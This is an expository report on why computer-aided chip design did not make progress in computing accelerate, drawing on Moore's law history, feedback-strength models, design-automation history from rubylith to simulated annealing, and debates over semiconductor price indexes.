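# Why computers that help design computers did not make progress in computing accelerate

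## The question and the test for accelerating growth

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a whole electronic circuit. Since the 1960s, engineers have designed chips with the help of computers that ran on earlier chips. Over the same decades, computing power grew enormously, at a roughly constant percentage rate. This is a little odd, because if better computers help engineers make better computers, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, and the growth rate might rise year after year. The question is why the growth rate did not keep rising.

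### Transistors, nodes and Moore's law

A transistor is an electrical switch whose on and off states stand for 1 and 0. A processor does everything with logic gates, which are circuits made of a few transistors that compute elementary operations such as "and" or "not".

Factories print chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, typically hundreds of chips to a wafer. The equipment, materials and recipes they use make up the process technology, and one generation of it is called a technology node. Traditionally, each new node made the smallest dimension that a factory could reliably print 30 percent smaller. A transistor then needed about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so about twice as many fitted on the same silicon, as the economist Kenneth Flamm explains in *Measuring Moore’s Law* (2020). The industry labels nodes with lengths in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but labels such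 as "5 nm" and "3 nm" no longer correspond to any physical feature of the chip, according to Singh, Sargent and Sutter (2023) in *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry*, a briefing for the US Congress.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an economical chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965, Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, put the interval at one year. According to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by the lithography engineer Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum, Moore counted the number of components at which the cost per component is lowest. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each until so many chips contain a fatal defect that the cost rises again. Better manufacturing increases the number of components at which the cost is lowest.

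In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling interval to two years. He attributed about half of the past growth to smaller components and larger chips, and the rest to engineers' cleverness in leaving less unused space between components. He expected the unused space to run out soon. The prediction held for processors, although the type of memory chip that had prompted it failed as a product.

### From specification to finished chip

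People begin designing a chip by specifying what it must do, how fast, and what it must connect to. They also choose an architecture, which is how the processor's transistors will carry out programs. Computers already help at this stage, because engineers can run software models of several architectures before anyone draws a circuit. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes student projects at five European universities that follow the main phases of industrial practice and use software from the first exercises to the finished layout.

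Engineers next describe the circuit's logic in a hardware description language, which is much like a programming language. The description states how data move between the chip's storage cells from one clock tick to the next. A program then translates it into a network of gates, a step called logic synthesis. According to *AutoEDA* (2025), the program first converts the text into an abstract network of very simple operations, then rearranges that network to shorten its delays, and finally replaces the pieces with standard gates from a library that the factory supplies.

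The network still has no shape. Layout gives it one, in five steps that *OpenLayout* (2026) lists:

- floorplanning divides the chip's area among its large blocks;
- power planning lays out the wires that bring in current;
- placement assigns a position to every gate;
- clock-tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal everywhere at nearly the same moment;
- routing draws the remaining wires through the metal layers above the transistors.

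Software does most of this work, within limits and targets that engineers set. The steps also interfere with one another. A poor floorplan makes a good placement impossible, and a crowded placement leaves no room for wires, so engineers often repeat placement and routing many times, according to *VeriLoC* (2025).

Alongside all of this work, engineers verify the design, checking before manufacture that it does what its specification says. They simulate the logic by having an existing computer imitate, step by step, a chip that does not exist yet. Other programs simulate the electrical behaviour of circuits, check the layout against the factory's rules, or prove mathematically that the network of gates still matches the original description. *Ic Design*, an overview by the engineers' association IEEE, covers all of these methods. The students in the European project also loaded their designs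 onto reprogrammable chips. Pezzarossa and colleagues conclude that a complete chip can fail even when a subsystem has passed its simulation.

The industry calls all this software electronic design automation (EDA), which this report shortens to "design automation". Its work mostly ends at tape-out, when the designers send the finished geometric data to the factory.

Another activity is fabrication, in which workers and machines coat a wafer with light-sensitive material, shine light through a mask that carries the circuit's pattern, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, add new material, clean, heat, and repeat. An advanced logic chip can need more than 1,000 such steps, and an order takes over four months on average, as Singh and colleagues report. Computers run the equipment and model the physics of individual steps, but the manufacturer still has to find the best temperatures and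 chemical mixtures, and does much of that work on real wafers. Test and packaging follow fabrication. Machines cut the wafer into chips, computer-controlled testers check them, and the good ones go into protective cases with electrical connections.

### The loop from chips back to chips

Computers therefore help at every stage, and chips make computers cheaper. Flamm describes the industry as a "self-reinforcing dynamical process" in which cheaper computing hardware made modelling and engineering cheaper, which helped lower the cost of the next chips. Besides circuit design, he lists better modelling software for materials, optics, precision manufacturing and factory automation. Computer makers were also the chip industry's largest customers, so cheaper chips led to more computer sales and a larger market for the next generation of chips.

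Such loops are common. Better steel, for example, was used to build better steel mills, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that arguably most technologies feed back on themselves in some way. Their paper is about whether AI could speed up its own development, but its general model of innovation fits chips just as well. In that model, whether progress accelerates depends almost entirely on how strong the loop is.

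### Exponential growth and accelerating growth

Growth accelerates, in the strict sense, when its percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Exponential growth does not accelerate in this sense, because its percentage rate and doubling time stay constant. People often call it "accelerating" because the amount added each year grows.

A chip technology that doubles every 24 months doubles five times in ten years, for 32-fold growth. If each doubling instead takes a tenth less time than the one before (24 months, then 21.6, then 19.4, and so on), the technology doubles about six and a half times in ten years, for about 96-fold growth.

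The sum of the intervals 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on approaches 20 years but never reaches it, so infinitely many doublings would have to occur just before year 20. No real technology can do that. A curve of this kind can describe growth for a limited period, but growth must fall below the curve before year 20.

### Feedback strength and its three regimes

The difference between the two curves comes down to one number. Let *A* be the level that the technology has reached, and let the rate of improvement be the amount added to *A* per year. Feedback strength is the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that a one percent rise in *A* causes, with other inputs such as researchers and money held fixed. Economists call a ratio of this type an elasticity. With φ for the feedback strength and *c* for the effect of all the other inputs, the simplest version is:

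rate of improvement = *c* × *A*^φ

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *A*^(φ − 1). The sign of the exponent determines which of three regimes applies. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology advances, unless the other inputs rise. If φ is 1, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises even if the other inputs stay constant, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

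With φ constant and other inputs fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. Doublings that shrink by a tenth, as in the example above, correspond to a feedback strength of about 1.15. At a strength of 0.5 every doubling takes 41 percent longer than its predecessor. If the first doubling takes two years in each case, the technology grows by these factors:

| Years elapsed | Feedback strength 0.5 | Feedback strength 1 | Feedback strength about 1.15 |
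|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 32 | 96 |
| 15 | 17 | 181 | about 9,100 |
| 19 | 24 | 724 | about 360 million |

After five years, the growth factors for strengths of 1 and about 1.15 are so close that ordinary noise in the data could hide the difference, but after fifteen years the difference is obvious. Half a century of records is therefore much stronger evidence about whether growth is accelerating than a few good years.

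### Why a real loop may accelerate nothing

The threshold is above zero because the growth rate is a percentage of a base that is itself growing, so computers can help engineers without raising it. Suppose a technology stands at level 100 and engineers add 40 points a year, or 40 percent. By the time it reaches 200, their better computers let the same engineers add 60 points a year. Yearly progress has risen by half, but 60 points on 200 is only 30 percent, so the growth rate has fallen. The feedback strength in this example is about 0.6.

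A loop with several links is even weaker if each link passes on only part of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, for illustration, that one percent better chips allow one percent more simulation, one percent more simulation raises the engineers' output by 0.3 percent, and one percent more engineering output speeds up progress by 0.5 percent. The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. When several loops run side by side, their strengths add up.

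The level already reached also affects progress directly, apart from anything computers do. Past success can make the next step easier, or harder once engineers have used up the easy improvements. If it makes the next step harder, the effect is negative and can cancel the gain from the loop. Whether progress accelerates depends on the sum of the two effects.

The strength of the feedback loop also doesn't have to stay constant. A project might have two necessary steps of 100 days each, done one after the other. Computers that do the first step ten times faster cut the total from 200 days to 110. Computers that do it a hundred times faster cut the total to 101, and speeding up that step alone can never cut it below 100. A loop of this kind can accelerate progress for a short time and then weaken.

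### Steady growth with fixed and with rising inputs

Two different histories can produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In one, the feedback strength is exactly 1, and constant research effort keeps yielding the same percentage gain. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge because even a slight deviation would make growth slow down or accelerate. In the other, the feedback strength is below 1, and the industry keeps increasing its research effort to compensate.

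If the strength is 0.5 and twice the effort brings twice the progress, then to keep doubling the technology every two years, the industry must raise its research effort by 41 percent every two years. After twenty years the technology has grown 1,024-fold and the effort 32-fold. A chart of the technology alone would look the same as one for a strength of 1 and fixed effort. But if effort stops growing, the next three doublings take about 2.4, 3.4 and 4.8 years, whereas with a strength of 1 they would still take two years each.

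Likewise, a spell of faster growth does not necessarily mean that the feedback strength went above 1, because firms may have put in more money and people. So the test for accelerating growth needs records of both what the industry achieved and what it put in. Cunningham and colleagues, relying on earlier estimates of research effort, place the strength well below 1 for semiconductors. Engineers' computers kept improving throughout the period those estimates cover, so the figure should already include most of the help the computers gave.

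### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations compete for why the loop did not make progress accelerate:

- Physics and fabrication set the pace, because transistors run into limits of size, voltage and heat, and factories have to work out each node on real wafers.
- Simulation and verification grow with the chip, so that each new design uses up the extra computing power that the previous generation provided.
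- Human work remains after automation, and whatever engineers still have to do themselves becomes a weak link, a step that others cannot replace and that limits the output of the whole process.
- Research and factories become more expensive with each doubling, so that the industry spends its gains on keeping the old pace.

They can overlap. *AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, connects the first with the last: as transistors approach a width of a few atoms, the engineering problems get harder, and the industry's spending on equipment and talent rises at an unsustainable rate.

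## How steady the pace was, 1959 to today

Any explanation has to fit a record of growth that is less steady than the straight line usually used to illustrate Moore's law. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, the economist Unni Pillai found that the speed of Intel's processors rose by 28.4 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, and 22.9 percent a year from 2001 to 2008. At those rates, speed doubles in about 33, 20 and 40 months. Seen from 2000, growth had arguably accelerated, but over the next eight years it was slower than it had been before 1990.

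In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi fitted separate trends to successive families of Intel processors. The transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, then about every 33 months, and then only every 54 months in the Pentium families of the 1990s. By this measure, growth slowed in that decade, even though processor speed rose fastest then.

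| Period | Transistor count or density | Interval between nodes | Performance on one program | Quality-adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1970 | components on the most complex chips double about every year (to 1975) | – | – | −21% a year for mainframe computers (1960–1965) |
| 1971–1989 | count doubles every 22 months, later every 33 | about 3 years | +28.4% a year | −21% a year for processors (1986–1989) |
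| 1990–2000 | count doubles every 54 months | 3 years, then 2 from the mid-1990s | +50.2% a year | −47% a year (1990–1999) |
| 2001–2008 | density doubles about every 35 months (2002–2012) | 2 years | +22.9% a year | −40.5% a year (2001–2004), −10% (2004–2006), −35% (2006–2009) |
| 2009–2019 | – | about 2 years until 2014, then 5 at Intel | +17% to +25% a year (2005–2016) | −13% a year (2009–2010), −3.5% (2010–2014), both disputed |

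The counts come from Tuomi and the node intervals from Flamm. Pillai measured performance up to 2008, and Flamm measured it after that. The processor prices up to 2004 come from studies Pillai collected, and the later prices come from Flamm. The density figure follows from numbers Intel showed its investors.

### How the measures are built

Some of the transistors on a processor chip compute, and others form cache, a small, fast memory. Memory packs far more densely than logic, so a designer can greatly raise the transistor count by adding cache. In 1998 Intel sold a 300 MHz Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A couple of months later it sold a second version with 19 million, and nearly all the extra transistors were cache.

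The analyst also has to choose a date for each chip. Tuomi gives the example of a 16-kilobit memory chip, which manufacturers offered in 1976 but whose shipments peaked around 1983. Moore's original observation was about the chip with the cheapest components, which would favour the later date, but most charts use the earlier one.

Measuring density, the number of transistors per unit of area, removes the effect of larger chips. A new node should double density. But Intel's figures, as Flamm reproduces them, show the average area per transistor shrinking by only 38 percent at each node from 130 to 22 nm, mainly because the wiring between transistors became more complex. Density rose about elevenfold over those five steps, whereas doubling at every step would have raised it 32-fold. Flamm is a little suspicious of these figures because the percentage reduction is exactly the same at every step,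 which suggests that Intel drew a trend instead of averaging real chips.

The time between nodes varies by chipmaker. Pillai dates each node by the first Intel processor made with it. By those dates, Intel took 18 years, from 1971 to 1989, to shrink the transistor tenfold, from 10 micrometres to 1. In the next 18 years it shrank the transistor another 22-fold. The time it took to halve a transistor's area therefore fell from about 2.7 years to 2.0. Intel's dates overstate how much the whole industry sped up, however, because part of Intel's gain came from catching up. According to Flamm, Intel was three years behind the memory makers in 1991 and drew level in 1997.

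Testers measure performance by timing a fixed set of programs. The best-known sets come from SPEC, an industry consortium, which publishes one for integer work, such as compressing video, and one for floating-point work, such as simulating fluids. SPEC has replaced the programs several times, and scores from different editions are not comparable, so anyone who wants a long series has to splice together scores from several editions. Tuomi adds that manufacturers learned to write compilers (the programs that translate software into machine instructions) that did especially well on the test programs.

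Quality-adjusted prices are the hardest to construct. A processor that costs $300 today does more than one that cost $300 five years ago, and the statistician has to put a value on the difference. In the matched-model method, the statistician follows each chip model from one price list to the next and averages the price changes. In the hedonic method, the statistician uses a regression to estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as clock rate (the number of steps a processor takes per second), number of cores or cache size, and then calculates how the price of a chip with fixed characteristics has changed. Tuomi cites two studies of personal computers in the late 1990s, one finding that prices fell by 41 percent a year and the other by about 17 percent.

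### One generation of chips

In an ideal generation, the measures all improve by the same factor. Suppose a new node shrinks features to the usual 0.7 of their previous width, doubling the transistors on a chip of the same size. Each transistor also switches in about 30 percent less time, which allows a clock about 40 percent faster. Designers can use the extra transistors to do more work at once, and Intel designer Fred Pollack observed that doubling the transistors made designs about 40 percent faster. The two gains multiply, so performance roughly doubles. If a square centimetre of finished wafer costs the same as before, so does the chip, and the cost per transistor and the price per unit of performance both halve.

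Pillai models performance as proportional to *T*^α / ℓ, where *T* is the number of transistors, ℓ is the length of one, and α measures how well the design turns extra transistors into speed. Firms raise *T* in proportion to 1/ℓ², which keeps the chip's area constant, so performance grows as 1/ℓ^(1 + 2α). Pollack's observation corresponds to an α of about 0.5, so shrinking ℓ to 0.7 of its previous value multiplies performance by 1/0.7², or about 2.

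Real generations depart from the ideal at several points, and each departure affects different measures:

- If the clock stops getting faster, the count still doubles but performance rises by only about 40 percent.
- If wiring takes up room, density rises by about 60 percent instead of doubling, although the calendar of nodes shows nothing unusual.
- If a square centimetre of wafer also costs 14 percent more, as it did on average at Intel's nodes from 130 to 22 nm, the cost per transistor falls by 29 percent instead of 50.
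- If the manufacturer keeps the saving as profit, the buyer's price does not fall at all.

The yearly growth in performance depends on both how long each manufacturing generation, or node, lasts and how much performance it adds. Performance that doubles every three years grows 26 percent a year, and performance that doubles every two years grows 41 percent a year. A gain of 40 percent every two years is about 18 percent a year. These rough figures are fairly close to the measured rates for the 1970s and 1980s, the 1990s, and the years after 2004, respectively. Two changes therefore account for most of the variation in the growth rate. Nodes began to arrive faster in the 1990s, and after about 2004 each node added less speed.

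Flamm dates the same swing more precisely, using SPEC scores for Intel's desktop processors. Integer performance grew by about 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, about a third a year until 2004, and 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Annual growth in floating-point performance fell from 64 percent to about a third and then to 25 percent. Pillai's 22.9 percent for 2001 to 2008 is an average over the last years of faster growth and the first years of slower growth.

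### Whether the industry followed one exponential

Tuomi claimed that Moore's law "never was valid", because no version of it described what the industry did. The easiest version to refute was the popular one, in which something doubles every 18 months. Moore never gave that figure, and said that a colleague at Intel had arrived at it by combining the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock frequency. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors. If that number had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors, but it had 42 million.

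The early years also fit the trend badly. Moore predicted in 1965 that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, but the memory chip he chose in 1975 to show that he had been about right stored only 16,384 bits. He said in 1979 that from 1965 to 1968 manufacturers could not sell chips anywhere near as complex as the trend allowed, because they did not know what to design. By then he called his curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted that year lay between one and three orders of magnitude below it.

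Processor speed did not grow smoothly either. Tuomi measured it using Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second. These rose about tenfold in the first ten years, but did not rise for about three and a half years after the 80286 processor of 1982. Tuomi links the pause to a gap between what factories could make and what customers could use. The chip market also collapsed in late 1984.

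How much this counts against Moore's law depends on how precise one expects it to be. With a doubling time of two years instead of 18 months, the prediction for the Pentium 4 is only about 10 million transistors too high, after growth of more than 18,000-fold. The average doubling time between the two chips is 24.5 months. Pillai's data give nearly the same figure. From 1971 to 2008, transistor length fell 222-fold and the transistor count rose with the 2.34th power of that reduction, which is equivalent to one doubling every two years.

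Tuomi's slow rates are also partly due to his sample. He included every processor Intel sold, with many versions of each design (18 of the Pentium II alone), some of them cheaper models or models for portable computers. A trend through all of them describes Intel's catalogue more than the most advanced chip it could make. On the other hand, the recovery to 42 million transistors by 2000 came largely from cache. A two-year doubling therefore describes the most complex processors well over three decades, but it can be quite inaccurate for any single decade and is a poor guide to how much logic engineers added.

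### How the start date changes the answer

Computer prices in the twentieth century seem to offer good evidence for acceleration, because they fell at an increasing rate. According to a study that Tuomi cites, quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34 percent from 1989 to 1994, and by 41 percent from 1994 to 1999.

Studies that begin earlier weaken the impression of acceleration. Quality-adjusted prices for mainframes, the large machines that preceded personal computers, fell by 22 percent a year from 1951 to 1984 according to one study, and by 27 percent a year from 1953 to 1972 according to another. Prices were therefore already falling faster in the 1950s and 1960s than desktop prices did from 1976 to 1989, when they fell by 18 percent a year. The comparison is loose because the machines and methods differ, but the 18 percent rate looks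 more like a slow period for a new product than computing's normal starting pace.

Flamm reports that official price indexes for desktop and laptop computers fell by as much as 40 percent a year in the late 1990s, but by mostly 10 to 20 percent a year in the 2010s. That would put the rate of decline back near, or below, its 1950s level.

Memory chips give the clearest case because the product changed less. Flamm's price index for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, fell by 45.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1980 and by 43 percent a year from 1980 to 1985. The decline then slowed to 25 percent a year and, in the early 1990s, to 17 percent. Flamm attributes this slow decade partly to trade disputes between the United States, Europe and the Asian producers. From 1995 to 1999 prices fell by 46 percent a year, which looks like a striking acceleration on a chart that starts in 1985 but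 was a return to the pace of 1974 to 1985. After 2011 the Korean export price of DRAM hardly moved for five years.

Prices are also an uncertain measure of technological progress, because shortages, price wars and profit margins affect them. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel caution against inferring the pace of technology from chip prices "even over moderately long periods". Pillai measured performance instead for the same reason. But the 1990s stand out in his series too, because the pace rose before them and fell afterward.

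### The dispute over prices after 2004

Official statistics showed that processor prices almost stopped falling after the mid-2000s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel concluded in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015) that the statistics were wrong. Their own index fell by 43 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official producer price index fell by 8 percent a year.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel blamed a change in how Intel set prices. In a later version of their paper (2017), they observed that over the 2000s Intel's posted prices came to change much less during a chip's life. Intel had formerly cut the price of an old model when a better one arrived, but later it tended to leave the old price alone and sell the better chip beside it. The matched-model method captures a price cut on an existing chip but misses the gain when a new chip offers more for the same money. So they used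 only prices from each model's first year on the market and measured quality by the chip's benchmark score alone.

Flamm agreed that Intel's list prices had stopped changing, but he rejected the conclusion. He built a hedonic index from those prices that accounted for architecture, clock rate, number of cores, cache, power consumption and other characteristics. The index fell by about 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004, by 10 percent a year until early 2006, by 35 percent a year until early 2009, and by 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to 2014.

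Flamm's main objection is that benchmark scores leave out things that affect both a chip's manufacturing cost and its price. To show how much this can matter, he simulated a market in which every chip became $10 cheaper. A regression with the full set of characteristics found a fall of about $10, while one with only speed found a fall of about $75. Sawyer and So found a similar effect in real data. They repeated the benchmark analysis using only first-year prices, and the rapid decline largely disappeared when they added chip characteristics to the benchmark scores. Flamm also notes that chips sell in small numbers during their first year, so an index based on that year gives most weight to products that few people were buying.

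The remaining possibility was that Intel gave large buyers secret discounts that grew as a chip aged. Flamm compared list prices with online shop prices for 163 processor models from 2000 to 2010 and found that the relation between them did not change after 2006. This makes growing discounts less likely but does not rule them out, because big computer makers negotiate their own contracts and the shop data end just before the years in which the two indexes differ most.

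If each new chip cost the same as the one it replaced, and buyers valued chips in proportion to their benchmark scores, performance growth of 17 to 25 percent a year would lower the quality-adjusted price by about 15 to 20 percent a year, which is between the two estimates. Two facts point to a slower decline. Intel was trying to raise its average selling price after 2010, and the official price index for computers, which depend on processors for their performance, had been falling slowly. Byrne and colleagues conceded the second fact, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, but suspected that the computer index might be faulty too.

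Flamm has the stronger argument on method, though the true rate is probably not as low as 3.5 percent. The disagreement hardly matters for the question of acceleration, because prices fell at a roughly steady rate even in the more optimistic index, by Byrne and colleagues. Flamm reports that the published version of that index shows prices falling by about 42 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 46 percent from 2004 to 2009, and 42 percent from 2009 to 2013.

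### Density and cost at recent nodes

Intel introduced its 14 nm node in 2014, a little over two years after its previous node. Its next node, 10 nm, did not reach customers in volume until late 2019, about five years later. Node names have since continued down to 5 and 3 nm, but they alone do not show how fast density is rising.

It was harder to tell whether transistors also stopped getting cheaper, because Intel published two incompatible histories. Its 2012 slides for investors showed the decline in cost per transistor speeding up from 17 percent a year in the mid-1990s to about 30 percent around the turn of the century, then slowing to 18 percent after 2007. Its 2015 slides showed declines of only 12 to 18 percent a year for the nodes from 2004 to 2012, then a faster decline of 19 percent a year. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from counting transistors on real processors to using a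 theoretical density that ignores much of the space taken up by wiring.

The acceleration in the newer slides also depended on Intel's expectation that the 10 nm node would arrive in 2017, which would have meant transistor costs falling by 21 percent a year. With the same cost estimate but the actual date of 2019, the decline is 9.7 percent a year.

Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom design chips but have other firms, called foundries, make them. In the 2010s all four complained that their manufacturing costs were no longer falling as they used to, or no longer falling at all. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20/22 nm node for their graphics chips and went five years, from 2011 to 2016, without moving to a new node. Intel could do better than these firms partly because it made hundreds of millions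 of processors a year and could spread the fixed costs of each design over far more chips.

### What has to be explained

Between 1959 and 2019 the rate of progress changed several times, in both directions. Component counts grew fastest in the first fifteen years. Performance grew fastest in the 1990s, when the interval between nodes shortened from three years to two. Intel's interval later lengthened to five. The growth rate did not keep rising from one period to the next in any of these measures, although engineers had better computers each time. An explanation therefore has to account for both a speed-up that lasted about a decade and the lack of a sustained one.

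## 1960s to 1980s: programs take over drawing, layout and logic design

The number of components on a chip doubled every year while people still drew chips largely by hand. After about 1975, as design programs were spreading, the doubling slowed to every two years. If better tools were enough to speed up progress, the doubling should have become faster. Part of the reason it did not lies in which tasks the programs left to people.

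### From hand-cut film to stored polygons

In the 1960s an engineer drew a circuit in pencil, transistor by transistor, and a layout designer turned the drawing into the shapes the factory would print. Drafters cut these shapes with knives into rubylith, a clear film with a red coating that peels off. They worked at hundreds of times the final size, with one sheet for each layer of the chip, and a camera shrank the sheets onto masks. Changing the circuit meant cutting film again, and people searched for mistakes by eye. Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002) starts its history of design software with rubylith and the drafting table.

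SPICE, a program from Don Pederson's group at the University of California, Berkeley, took over the electrical calculations. The engineer gives it a list of components and their connections. The currents into each connection point must add up to zero, which gives one equation per point, with the voltages as unknowns. A transistor's current is not proportional to its voltage, so the program cannot solve the equations directly. It guesses the voltages, replaces each transistor's curve with a straight line near the guess, solves the easier equations, and repeats from the new voltages until they stop changing. Then it moves a tiny step forward in time and solves for the voltages again. The result is a graph of every voltage over time, which engineers had estimated by hand or measured on a model wired up from separate parts.

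Intel's engineers did most of their design work in the 1970s with pencil and paper, according to *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016). They had their own version of SPICE, but could use it only on circuits of up to a few hundred transistors. This history, which also appeared as *Such a CAD!* (2010), comes from four people who built or managed Intel's design tools. They warn that their memories may contain errors, and they are not neutral about how well the tools worked.

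Drawing moved to computers in the same decade. Intel's drafters entered each shape as a polygon into a dedicated machine that stored the coordinates of the shape's corners. They could then copy a memory cell thousands of times, or change one shape without cutting a new sheet. Checking programs flagged every line too thin and every gap too narrow for the factory to print. Together, the machine and the programs replaced the knives and much of the checking by eye, but a person still had to decide where each shape went.

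### Moore's explanation for the slowdown

By 1975 the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, or 16 doublings in 16 years. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided this growth into three factors:

- The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, which accounts for 4.3 doublings.
- Lines and the gaps between them had become finer, from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. On the trend Moore fitted, this raised density about 32-fold, or by 5 doublings.
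- Larger chips and finer lines together explain a factor of 640. That left a factor of about 100, or 6.6 doublings, which Moore assigned to "circuit and device cleverness".

Engineers had found ways to isolate components in less space, use less area for wiring, and make components as small as the printed lines allowed. Moore calculated this factor as what remained after accounting for the other two, so it also includes any error in them. Still, it was the largest of the three, and it came from people's work. Mollick (2006), in a similar breakdown of the growth in density, links technical cleverness to the chip design process.

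Moore saw no reason for chips to stop growing or for lines to stop getting finer at the usual rate, but unused space on the chip was running out. In the memory chip he used as his example, the components were already at the minimum spacing and needed no contacts inside the array. He thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Without the gains from cleverness, the remaining 640-fold growth over 16 years is one doubling every 1.7 years, close to the two-year interval he forecast for the end of the decade.

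Moore wrote that manufacturing would continue on trend but that designers were running out of space to save. His revision is easy to misread as a forecast of manufacturing trouble. Microprocessor Report (2004), for example, attributes it to new manufacturing challenges governed by the laws of physics.

Design programs could do little about this, because drawing a layout faster does not make it denser. At Intel, the densest circuits of the 1970s came from tricks that engineers worked out by hand, and many of these were so irregular that software could not represent them as ordinary gates.

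### Too few people to draw the chips

In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?*, from January 1979, Moore (1979) worried more about designing chips than about fitting more components on them. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, was then the name for coming chips with 100,000 transistors or more. Moore plotted the person-months needed to define, design and lay out a complex chip, and found that they had doubled every two years and eight months since 1959. With wages and computer support costs rising by 10 percent a year, the design cost doubled every two years. The number of components per chip was by then also doubling every two years, so the design cost per component had stopped falling. The manufacturing cost of a chip hardly depended on how many components it carried, so design was becoming the larger expense.

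Moore's two doubling times imply that designers were becoming more productive, but slowly. If components double every 24 months and effort every 32, the components designed per person-month double only every eight years.

At the same conference, Bill Lattin of Intel reported in *VLSI Design Methodology* (1979) that a layout designer completed five to ten transistors a day, including checking and corrections, even with an interactive drawing system. The number had fallen as chips grew. At such rates, a chip with 100,000 transistors would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug. Lattin thought an effort of that size would be almost impossible to manage, and he expected factories to be able to make chips that designers could not lay out in time.

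Lattin's remedy was to have designers draw a cell once and let the computer copy it, since the copies took almost no extra work. He measured this repetition by dividing the total number of transistors on a chip by the number that people had drawn individually. The ratio was about 1.1 for Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 and 4.4 for the 8086 of 1978. He expected that a ratio between 10 and 20 would cut the layout of the 100,000-transistor chip from 60 person-years to five.

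### The Mead–Conway method

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of the research laboratory Xerox PARC turned such ideas into a textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980). Their method was more a set of restrictions than a program. Designers stated every width and gap as a multiple of one length, λ, so they could learn a short list of rules and reuse a layout when the factory could make finer lines. They built chips from regular blocks with orderly wiring between them, and let signals change only in step with a clock.

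The clock rule had the largest effect on later software. Engineers had usually worked out what a circuit computes at the same time as they worked out exactly when each signal arrives. With a strict clock, signals settle before the next step, so a logic designer needs to know only their final values. Someone else makes sure the clock is slow enough. A program can then simulate the chip one clock step at a time and ignore delays, which takes far less computation.

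Regular blocks such as the programmable logic array also suited programs. This array is a grid in which the presence or absence of a transistor at each crossing determines what the circuit computes. The Berkeley program Espresso made these grids smaller. It starts from a list of the input combinations that should switch an output on, merges those that differ only in an input that makes no difference, and drops any that others already cover. Each entry it removes saves a row of the grid. Engineers could already do this on paper, but it was only practical for a handful of inputs.

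A group at Berkeley tested the approach on a whole processor, RISC I, which had only 31 simple instructions. Patterson and Séquin (1982), in *A VLSI RISC*, compared the effort with that for commercial chips of the time:

| Chip | Transistors | Drawn individually | Months to first silicon | Person-months of design and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zilog Z8000 | 17,500 | 3,500 | 30 | 130 |
| Motorola 68000 | 68,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 170 |
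| Intel 43201 | 110,000 | 5,600 | 33 | 260 |
| Intel 43202 | 49,000 | 9,500 | 33 | 270 |
| Intel 43203 | 60,000 | 5,700 | 21 | 180 |
| RISC I | 44,000 | 1,800 | 19 | 27 |

RISC I took between a fifth and a tenth as much effort as the other chips. Patterson and Séquin credit partly the simple instruction set and partly Berkeley's design software, especially the colour layout editor Caesar. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the tools helped, because RISC I was a research prototype, and a manufacturing fault meant its first chips worked only partially. Its simplicity also left less to design, whatever tools were used. The circuits that control the execution of instructions took up 6 percent of the chip, compared with about half on most of the others.

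These figures support Lattin's idea. The layout of the Motorola 68000 took 70 person-months, or about six person-years, which is far closer to his estimate for regular chips than to his 60 person-years. Its designers drew about two transistors per person per working day, no faster than Lattin's colleagues, but they had far fewer transistors to draw.

### Placement by simulated annealing

Copying works for memory and for circuits that handle many bits in parallel, but not for control logic, in which nearly every gate has its own function and connections. To automate its design, engineers needed standard gates that a program could move around, and the circuits of the 1970s did not allow that.

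Intel then built its processors in NMOS technology, in which a gate works only if its transistors have the right relative sizes, so engineers sized many gates individually. With the 80386 processor, begun in 1982, Intel moved to CMOS, which uses much less power because its gates draw almost no current when they are not switching. CMOS gates also reach their full output voltage whatever their transistor sizes, so engineers could draw each type of gate once, at a standard height, and keep it in a library. The next step in automation thus depended on a new process technology that Intel had adopted mainly for other reasons.

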